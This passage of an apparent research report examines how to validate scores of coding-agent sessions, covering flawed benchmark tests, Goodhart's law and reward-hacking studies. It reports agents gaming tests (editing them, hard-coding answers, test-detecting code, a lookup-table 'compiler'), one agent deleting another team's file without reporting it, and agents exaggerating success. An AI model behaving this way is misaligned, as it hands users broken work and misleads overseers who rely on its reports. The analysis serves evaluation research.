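*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that 81.5% of agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified edit a test file. But the agents wrote most of these tests after the fix, and few of the tests failed first and then passed. A test written after the fix can repeat the agent's mistake. In Session A, the quick fix to the invoicing program was wrong, but a new test with a date-only invoice would still have passed. The researchers also planted small artificial bugs in the patched code. The benchmark's tests caught 77.1% of these bugs. The agents' tests caught fewer, but they caught 22.7% of the ones the benchmark's tests missed.

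A test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards is better evidence, because the fix must have changed something the test checks. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWEPatchTest* that such a test can still accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one. They built a benchmark of 82,579 patches to measure how often generated tests do either.

The tests already in a repository mostly check that existing behaviour still works. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 39 sources, distinguishes tests that were available during the work from tests held back until it was finished. An agent can keep revising its code until the available tests pass, so passing them is weaker evidence that the code handles cases they leave out.

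Hidden tests avoid that problem but may cover little of the program. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the official fix changed. A patch can therefore break something elsewhere and still pass. In one case from the mathematics library SymPy, a passing patch did not raise an error that the official fix raises when a point has a complex coordinate.

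Reviewers can miss faults that only a measurement would reveal. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which agents claimed to make a program faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. Such tests are reasonable for guarding existing behaviour, but they can't show that the program got faster.

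### Static analysis and security checks

Static analysis examines code without running it. Type checkers find values of the wrong type, linters find suspicious or untidy code, and security scanners look for known dangerous patterns or leaked passwords. If the agent runs these tools, their results appear in the log and are easy to include in a session score.

Outcome checks cover only part of correctness. A type checker would accept the invoicing program with or without its bug, because "before" and "on or before" are both valid date comparisons. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a developer's account of using such tools on a real application, warns of "a false sense of security". Each new set of rules turned up both real problems and irrelevant warnings. The developer let the agent suppress warnings or raise limits when it saw good reason, and it often raised the limit on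 function complexity. A clean report may therefore mean that the agent relaxed the rules.

### Twelve simple tasks that no agent solved

Twelve of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in *Beyond Resolution Rates* needed a change of ten lines or fewer in one file, yet all 19 agents failed them. Human annotators had estimated that four of these tasks would take less than 15 minutes and the other eight less than an hour. The best agent found the right file in all twelve tasks and edited it in ten. Its fixes passed its own tests but failed the benchmark's.

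One task concerns the Matplotlib library, which doubles a figure's resolution for display on some high-resolution Mac screens and keeps the original value in a separate variable. When a user saved a figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects, Matplotlib stored the doubled value. Loading the figure doubled it again, so 200 dots per inch became 400 and then 800. The official fix adds three lines that restore the original value before saving.

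The best agent spent 61 steps on this bug. It found the file that needed changing and understood that the resolution was doubling, but it tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files of display code. The benchmark's tests check the saving step, which still stored whatever value the figure had at the time. The log contains little that would lower a session score, because the agent found the right file, diagnosed the doubling and passed its own checks.

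*Beyond Resolution Rates* concludes that in ten of the twelve tasks the agents changed the wrong part of the program, usually fixing a symptom instead of its cause. But the tests may be at fault in at least two of those ten. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) uses those two as examples of tasks with overspecified tests, which require details that the task description never mentions.

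In one of these, the bug report says that a date field in Django crashes when someone submits a very large number. The test requires the fixed field to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. In the other, the bug report is about joining two kinds of text in a page template, but the test also requires Django to add two numbers whose calculation it has postponed.

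The Matplotlib test is easier to defend, because the bug report was about saved figures. Even there, the study judged the agent's patch by comparing it with the official one. Someone would have to save and reload a figure on an affected Mac to find out whether the patch also fixed the problem for users.

### Wrong patches that pass

*SWE-Bench+* (2024), the first manual audit of passing patches, examined 251 patches from the original SWE-bench. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), the patches came from SWE-agent with GPT-4, and 12.75% of them were wrong. In another 32.67%, the bug report already contained the solution. A later study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified found that an average of 7.8% of patches were wrong.

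*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched much harder for errors, using GPT-5 to write new tests in two stages. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code connected to the official fix, including lines that earlier tests never reached. It then produced subtly wrong versions of the fix that passed the existing tests, and wrote more tests to catch them. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified.

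The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The first-place submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth. An earlier tool, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, about 1%, so an audit that finds few wrong patches may have used weak tests.

Some of the rejected patches may be correct, though. A manual inspection showed that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the official fix. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%. Yu and colleagues also read 100 rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. But every category in this review was a type of error, so we can't learn from it how many of the 100 were correct.

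Yu and colleagues' opening example is debatable. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts the password only as text. The official fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches skipped this step and still passed, because the original test used a text password. They would crash if someone had entered the password as a number. The patches are wrong only if a programmer should have expected numeric passwords, which Yu and colleagues' summary of the task description doesn't mention.

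### Right patches that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that the task description didn't state. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, so every patch that uses another name fails before the test starts. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

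OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so these percentages apply only to those tasks. It found about 82 faulty ones, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

A pass on such a task may come from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce official fixes or exact details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one, the hidden tests required a specific parameter, which GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes in its reasoning. Another agent could write equally good code but fail because it named the parameter differently. Validating a session score on these two outcomes would test it against a difference unrelated to how well either agent worked.

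Aggarwal and Hu extended the search to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, and rated how far the tests went beyond the description. A task counted as overspecified only if both models rated it that way. On tasks already known to be overspecified or not, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. It flagged 23% of the 500 tasks, including 85% of those that none of the top 30 submissions had solved.

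The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests. Each revised set still had to reject the unfixed program and accept both the official fix and patches that had passed before. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, 61% passed the looser versions. One bug report for the code checker Pylint named the folder where the program should store its data, but the test required a different folder. The top 30 submissions all failed the original test and passed the looser one.

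This 61% is an upper limit, since a looser test can also let wrong patches through. The looser Pylint test would accept a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint`, which the report doesn't support. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. They looked at several of these patches, and most had missed a case that the original test was right to check.

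Even so, many of the failures are doubtful. The top 30 submissions failed 3,838 times in total, and 1,331 (35%) of those patches passed the looser tests.

The two kinds of error partly cancel in a leaderboard score. Each top submission would lose an average of about 73 solved tasks under the tests from Yu and colleagues and gain about 45 under the looser tests. A submission with 370 solved tasks would therefore drop to 342, or from 74% to 68%. But the errors add up for someone validating a session score, because as many as 118 of that submission's 500 runs, or 24%, would have the wrong label. This is a rough upper estimate, since both audits probably count some patches wrongly and their lists of top submissions differ slightly.

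### SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, with longer tasks that models were less likely to have memorised, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the true number could be higher. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one task's description called for a single space but its hidden test expected two.

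Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may come from weak tests. The engineers named low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the investigating agents named it in 4.1%. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points. That drop was slightly larger than on SWE-bench Verified, so harder tasks evidently don't come with better tests.

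DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, tries to avoid these faults by not reusing old changes. Epoch AI, a research group, describes it as 113 newly written tasks with handwritten checks of what the program does, whatever the code looks like inside. Datacurve compared the two benchmarks on 30 random tasks from each, using ten model configurations and three attempts per task. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports the error rates:

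| Benchmark | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The direction of Datacurve's result is believable, but Datacurve was testing its own product and used a language model to judge which patches were correct. Li's comparison with test results showed that such judges often accept wrong patches, so some of the patches that SWE-bench Pro rejected and the model judged correct may have been wrong.

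Ganhotra argues for a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). Anyone publishing a score would also have to publish the audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. The second score would be especially useful for session scores, because if a session score's AUC changes a lot when the doubtful tasks are removed, part of the original figure came from faults in the tests.

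### What maintainers accept

Maintainers can notice problems that no one wrote a test for. In METR's study, they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The reviews were fairly realistic, because the maintainers worked on three projects they knew and weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. But they couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the agents couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor normally would.

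Rejections based only on poor code quality aren't evidence about correctness, and individual decisions are also unreliable. The maintainers turned down many of the human-written patches, which had already been merged, even though they rated the average one as about 90% of the way to being ready.

METR found far fewer wrongly rejected patches than Aggarwal and Hu did. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. With so few tasks, the true share could be close to 20%, but that is still well below Aggarwal and Hu's 35%. The two studies used different standards. A maintainer may reject a working patch because it is badly written, while a loosened test may accept a patch that doesn't fully work. METR's sample also included older models, whose failures may more often have been real. The true share probably lies between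 the two figures, and finding it would require maintainers to review the patches that passed only the loosened tests.

### How wrong labels distort a validation

Suppose a researcher tests a session score on 200 sessions, of which 100 pass hidden tests and 100 fail. All the failing sessions contain wrong code, but so do 15 of the passing ones.

Suppose also that the score is fairly good at recognising correct code, with a true AUC of 0.80, and that it treats the 15 wrong passes like any other wrong session. When the researcher compares a random pass with a random failure, the pass is really correct 85% of the time, and the score ranks such pairs correctly 80% of the time. In the other 15%, both sessions are wrong and the score can only guess:

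measured AUC = 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.755

The score looks worse than it is. Even a perfect score would reach only 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.925.

The opposite happens if the 15 wrong passes look like good sessions, as Session A did. Suppose the score gives them the same range of values as correct sessions, and ranks both above the failures 80% of the time. The measured AUC is then 0.80. But the score really has to separate 85 correct sessions from 115 wrong ones, and for 15 of those it does no better than guessing:

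true AUC = (100 × 0.80 + 15 × 0.50) / 115 = 0.76

Precision, the share of approved sessions that are correct, can fall much more. Suppose the score approves 44 sessions, of which 40 passed the tests and 4 failed. Its measured precision is 40/44, or 91%. If 15% of the 40 are wrong, the same rate as among all passing sessions, only 34 are correct and the true precision is 77%. If all 15 of the wrong sessions that passed are among those approved, precision drops to 25/44, or 57%. In that case, a team that skipped review because of the 91% figure would let through 19 faulty sessions instead of the 4 it expected.

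Failures that are really correct make the measured AUC less accurate still. If the score depends only on whether the code is correct, and not on what the tests decided, both errors fit into one formula:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of passes where the code is wrong, and b is the share of failures where the code is right. With a = 0.15, b = 0.20 and a true AUC of 0.80, the measured AUC is 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.15 − 0.20) = 0.695. Errors of this kind pull the measured AUC towards 0.5 but don't make it reach 0.5, so they are unlikely to explain why early monitors had a within-task AUC of almost exactly 0.50.

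The wrong labels are concentrated in certain tasks. Twenty-five patches left out the same password conversion, and 30 failed the same Pylint test. Running more agents on those tasks would add more sessions with the same wrong label, so a larger sample wouldn't correct the result unless it also included more tasks.

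## What happens when the score becomes the target

Most of the studies so far tested scores on sessions in which nobody was trying to raise the score. That changes once a company trains an agent on a score, judges developers by it or has to show a rising trend. Most session scores are easy to raise without improving the code, so an AUC measured before the change may not hold afterwards. This is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control.

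### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy (here the session score) can stop tracking the goal (here correct code).

Regressional Goodhart happens even if everyone is honest. If a score is quality plus random error, the top-scoring sessions tend to combine good work with a lucky error. When both are normally distributed and independent, and the error averages zero, the expected quality of a session is:

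expected quality = average + (score − average) × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

Suppose the average is 70 and the two variances are equal. A session that scores 90 then has an expected quality of 70 + 20 × 1/2 = 80. This is still higher than the expected quality of a session that scores 80, which is 75.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scores. A session score might have an extreme error when a program passes nearly every visible test because the answers are hard-coded.

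In extremal Goodhart, a relationship found in ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes. Sessions with fewer failed commands may have better work as long as agents do similar amounts of testing. But in many sessions with no failed commands, such as Session A, the agent hardly tested anything.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Agents that spend more of their steps on validation solve more tasks, but this may be because stronger models do both. If so, making a weak agent run more tests would raise its score without improving its code. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example with answer length. If informative answers happen to be longer, a score may reward length, and selecting on that score produces longer answers that are no better. Selecting on the wrong feature can also do harm. The OpenHands critic's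 selections were worse than chance, apparently because it gave higher scores to the weaker model's runs.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from those of whoever set the target. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Similarly, if a company pays a bonus for each commit, programmers may split the same code into more commits.

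### Same code, different scores

Session B, the careful session in the invoicing example, scored 50 under agtrace's formula because it had two turns with a failing test and three slow commands. An agent, a developer and a team could each raise that score in a different way and still end up with the same correct fix.

| What changes | Findings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 50 |
| The agent skips the failing tests and the old reports | 0 | 100 |
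| The developer spreads the work over five sessions | 1 in each | 90 on average |
| The team turns off the check for slow commands | 2 | 80 |

An agent trained or prompted to raise a score controls nearly everything in its own log. It can write easy tests and pass them, commit more often, or avoid visible errors by running fewer commands that might fail. Skipping the tests did no damage in Session B because the fix was already right, but the same habit could let a wrong fix through in another session.

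Developers also control when a session starts and ends, what they ask for and what they say to the agent. If each correction to the agent lowers the score, a developer can fix the code by hand instead. Choosing easy tasks or splitting one change into several commits raises the average too.

A team can make its scores trend upward by tuning the formula, without changing any session. It can lower a penalty, move a threshold or leave out a category of work. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing the grades. A sensible correction to the formula can have the same effect. For example, the gptme agent's grader began giving 0.35 instead of 0.25 to monitoring sessions that found nothing to do. If such sessions made up 30% of the total, this change alone would raise the average grade by 0.03. Rescoring the old sessions under the new rules would remove the false trend.

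Manheim and Garrabrant's argument about people and organisations is theoretical. The evidence about agents is much more direct, because researchers can give them thousands of tasks and see what they do.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of the tests measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The results below are for a selection of the 20 models tested.

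| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

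The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be luck, but small ones may not mean much. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test also doesn't directly measure wrong code, since deleting another team's file counts as cheating whether or not the agent's own code works. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes them harder for outsiders to check.

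For session scores, the difference in cheating rates between models matters more than any single rate. If one agent cheats in 1% of such situations and another in 60%, a score that cheating can raise will be biased towards the second agent.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter tests from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, so that the tests contradicted the task description. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, so a function that should return 2 for certain inputs might have to return 3. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two incompatible results. For SWE-bench, the researchers removed every altered test that the official fix or an empty patch could pass.

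The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions told them not to change the tests and to give the description priority over them, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

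The methods also varied by model. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised a particular test, gave a different answer the second time it ran, or returned an object that counts as equal to anything.

These rates don't measure how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists. But the situation isn't purely artificial, because some SWE-bench Verified tasks also have tests that go beyond the description. On these tasks, an honest agent may fail while one that tailors its code to the tests passes.

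Instructions can greatly change how often a model cheats. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the stricter instructions lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. A plain request not to cheat may have no effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 METR result in which adding "Please do not cheat" left the cheating rate at 80%.

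Some apparent cheating comes from unclear rules. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to show its own ability at chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts, but in none of five attempts after Hoang added a definition of "your own ability".

### Visible and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied tasks that agents could solve honestly. Agents had to build 30 programs from a written specification, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, while held-out tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test would do both in one query. The measure is a simple difference:

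gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on held-out tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how a search program chose which versions to develop further. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, so a session score based on visible tests would have been perfect.

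In the most extreme case, the agent Codex had to write a compiler. An early version, a real compiler of 7,900 lines, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their output in a table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Because the search program chose by visible score, it kept the table and discarded the compiler. The highest score had by far the largest error, which is the problem the 2024 analysis of Goodhart's law warns about.

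Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. Combining features is also harder than building them one by one, so an unfinished program has a gap even without an exploit. Either way, the visible score overstates the program's quality.

*Building to the Test* (2026) reports a similar failure in agents that had to write a reusable library. When they had access to the tests, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. Hiding the tests would not have been enough, because agents without them built too little of the library.

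### Training on an exploitable score

Training can strengthen these habits because an agent that cheats successfully gets the same reward as one that solves the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function used in grading. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The closely related DeepSeek-V3, which did not have the same reinforcement learning (training by reward), cheated in 0.6% of cases.

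Some models learn to cheat faster than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for exploits. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried cheating over to new problems much more readily.

We have less evidence from ordinary work. Rogero cites an analysis in which the research group Transluce searched the SWE-chat sessions described earlier for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened a review process. Transluce found severe cases in nearly 2% of sessions. That is far below the rates on impossible tasks, as we would expect when most requests have an honest solution.

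### When the agent sees its own grade

Some tools feed their results back to the agent. One of them, sesh, which counts commits and tests in its grades, can turn its findings into rules and write them into CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Claude Code. It can also add feedback on a session to that file, or let the agent analyse itself while it works.

The sample profile from sesh includes a recommendation to commit after each logical unit of work. If the agent follows this rule, it will make more commits and its grade may rise, even if it writes the same code. The next report would then make the rule look effective. Another recommendation, to read a file before editing it, is more likely to improve the code, but following it also removes an error that sesh counts. The team can't tell from the grade which of the two rules improved the code.

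The sesh package's description includes no measurement of whether these rules lead to more correct code. The package has a command that compares the outcomes of two sessions, but two sessions usually differ in their tasks as well as their instructions.

Experiments with other kinds of feedback give mixed results. As described earlier, when Claude Sonnet 4 advised agents during their work, a small model solved more tasks and a larger one solved fewer. Zhong and colleagues told agents which tests had failed and let them try again. Averaged over their models, this raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Agents didn't see a session score in either experiment, so showing them one could have a larger or smaller effect.

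### Combining several signals

A mixed score may be harder to game than a single number. The best evidence is in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which reports the results of adding two safeguards to training on tests. A judge removed tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and a monitor looked for forbidden shortcuts in the agent's actions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

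The sum of the two shares fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. A team that looked only at test results would have concluded that the safeguards made the agent worse. The Qwen Team introduced both safeguards together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

Runs that take shortcuts don't always pass more often, either. In the same team's training data, where the environments already had some protection, runs that tampered with the test machinery passed 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. Runs that found a copy of the solution passed 72.3% of the time. Agents may tamper more when they are already stuck, so these figures don't measure the effect of the shortcut itself.

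Mixing signals helps much less if they share a weakness. For example, an agent can improve its scores for failed commands, slow commands and repeated actions all at once by doing less. In SpecBench, adding visible tests that combined features of the same program reduced the gap for the database from 35 to 9 points but increased the gap for the compiler by 25 points. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve, so developers have to keep revising the checks.

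### Hidden checks and audits

Hiding the tests brought cheating in ImpossibleBench close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored most of the lost performance. Read-only access worked well against models that mainly edited tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing code to recognise a particular test. Zhong and colleagues also let agents stop and ask for human help, which lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. A session score that treats stopping as failure would discourage agents from asking for help instead of cheating.

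In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, closing loopholes with simple changes to the environments cut the rate of cheating by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and agents completed as many tasks as before. But Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that scores can drop when agents lose access to known fixes. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under stricter conditions.

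Held-out tests may add little when an LLM judge is already reading the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests with LLM judges and with a check for edited test files. The judges were very good at finding clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Hard-coded answers are easy to see in a short program, but on the more complex SWE-bench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, judges caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating. Held-out tests can still be useful for catching honest mistakes, because those don't look suspicious to a judge.

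The case for rotating audits is based more on reasoning than on direct tests. OpenAI's finding that models could reproduce official SWE-bench fixes shows what can happen to a fixed check. Random sampling also makes an audit hard to prepare for. If 10% of the high-scoring sessions contained wrong code, a reviewer who checked 30 of them at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one faulty session, but would still have to recognise the fault.

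### Scores used only for inspection

Agents and developers have less reason to game a score that only helps a reviewer choose what to read. In agnitripathi's *Your coding agent can cheat on its tests*, a tool called shipready examined eight published runs by one agent and correctly predicted which four had passed the benchmark's tests. It also flagged three of those four because the agent had edited its own test files, and the tool's developer confirmed the edits by hand.

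In one of these runs, the agent correctly fixed a bug in the package manager conan but changed a test to match its own assumption. The benchmark restored the original test before grading, so its result didn't reveal the change. The change is useful for a reviewer to know about, but it would be a poor reason to mark the run as a failure because most agent patches edit a test file.

Eight runs are too few to estimate how accurate shipready is, and none of these studies tested the same score both as an inspection aid and as a target. The advantage of using a score as an inspection aid could also shrink if managers count how often each developer's sessions need a closer look, because developers would again have a reason to keep their scores high.

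## What a sound validation study would require

A team can test a session score on its own work, but this takes a few thousand labelled runs and several months of waiting for late defects to appear. The results only show whether high-scoring sessions tend to produce correct code. The team would need a separate experiment to find out whether raising the score improves the code.

### The decision and the formula

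The team should start by naming the decision that the score will serve, because different decisions need different evidence.

| Decision | What the team has to measure |
|---|---|
| Which sessions to read | how much more common faulty code is among low-scoring sessions than in a random sample |
| Which of several attempts to keep | how often the correct attempt scores higher than the faulty one |
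| Which changes to merge without review | how many high-scoring sessions contain faulty code |
| Which tool or instruction to adopt | whether it produces more correct code in a randomized test |

Suppose a company wants to merge changes without review when the session scores at least 90. The team should write down the formula, the threshold and what counts as faulty code before anyone looks at outcomes. Otherwise it can get a good result by trying enough formulas. If it tried 20 useless formulas, unrelated to each other, on 210 correct and 210 faulty sessions, the best would have an AUC of about 0.55 by luck.

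An early warning can use only what the log contains when the warning is issued, but a study can easily include later information by accident. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a published monitor called Automata on unfinished runs. Its AUC was 0.63 when they cut each log at a quarter of its final length, but 0.57 when they cut it after a similar but fixed number of turns. The first method uses information about the future, because a session's final length is unknown while it is still running.

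### Sampling and labelling

The sample has to include sessions at every score level, and the team has to correct for how it chose those sessions. Suppose 9,000 sessions score high and 5% of them are faulty, while 1,000 score low and 40% are faulty. If the team labels 500 from each group, it will find about 25 faulty sessions with high scores and 200 with low ones. Without a correction, it might conclude that only 11% of faulty sessions get a high score (25 of 225). Weighting each group by its real size gives the true figure of 53% (450 of 850).

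The people who write the hidden tests should work from the user's request, without seeing the log or the score. Expert reviewers should see the code but not the score or the name of the model. Because tests are often wrong, a second reviewer should settle any disagreement between the tests and the first reviewer. The team should then follow the merged code for a fixed period, such as six months, and record which sessions introduced defects.

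Developers shouldn't see the scores during the study. If they check low-scoring sessions more carefully and repair the faults before merging, those sessions will have fewer later defects, and the score will seem to predict defects less well than it does.

Ordinary work provides only one attempt at each request, so the team also needs to replay past requests. It can take several hundred, restore each project to its earlier state, and have the agent attempt each request at least five times. It should develop the score on some repositories and models and keep others for the final test. A score that relies on patterns specific to one model will probably do worse on the held-out models.

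### What the score adds to cheap baselines

A score is only worth computing if it improves on information the team already has. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared three predictors on 6,727 runs by 17 models in ten kinds of work. The first used only the results of the model's other attempts at the same task, which measure how hard the task is for that model. The second used only the log of the current run, and the third used both.

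| Information used | Pooled AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Other attempts at the task | 0.894 | 0.103 |
| Log of the current run | 0.726 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.923 | 0.103 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Adding the complete log to the task's history improved the ranking a little but didn't make the probabilities more accurate.

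When a request is new, the team has no other attempts at it, but it always has the request's text and the repository's name. On two collections of coding runs, predictions from these alone had pooled AUCs of 0.60 and 0.62, so a session score that reaches 0.65 on similar data may add very little.

Session length is another baseline that is easy to compute. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that whether longer sessions are better or worse depends on whether the comparison holds the agent or the task fixed, so the team has to learn the direction from its own data. The project's existing tests are the most important baseline for a score that already counts passing tests. If the score predicts correctness no better than the last test run does, the rest of the formula is unnecessary.

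The team should report each measure for the baselines alone and for the baselines plus the score. The main measure for choosing between attempts is within-task AUC. Srinivasan and colleagues reported it separately for tasks that the agent solved less than 25% of the time, 25% to 75% of the time, and more than 75% of the time. This breakdown would show whether a score works only on hard tasks.

To use the score to decide which changes can skip review, the team needs to know how well the score is calibrated and how many defects would be missed. Suppose the team labels 2,100 sessions and finds 210 faulty ones, and that 1,000 of the sessions score at least 90, including 40 of the faulty ones. If the team merged the changes from those 1,000 sessions without review, 4% of them would be faulty, and 19% of all faulty changes would escape review. Picking 1,000 sessions at random would let through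 about 100 faulty ones, so the score is useful. Whether 4% is acceptable depends on what a defect costs the company.

### How many sessions the study needs

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, give a formula for the uncertainty of an AUC. They developed it for doctors rating medical images, but it works for any score. With F faulty sessions, C correct ones and an expected AUC of A, the standard error is:

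SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (F − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (C − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (F × C) )

Q1 is the chance that two random faulty sessions both score lower than a random correct one. Q2 is the chance that one random faulty session scores lower than two random correct ones. Before the study, the team can estimate them as Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A).

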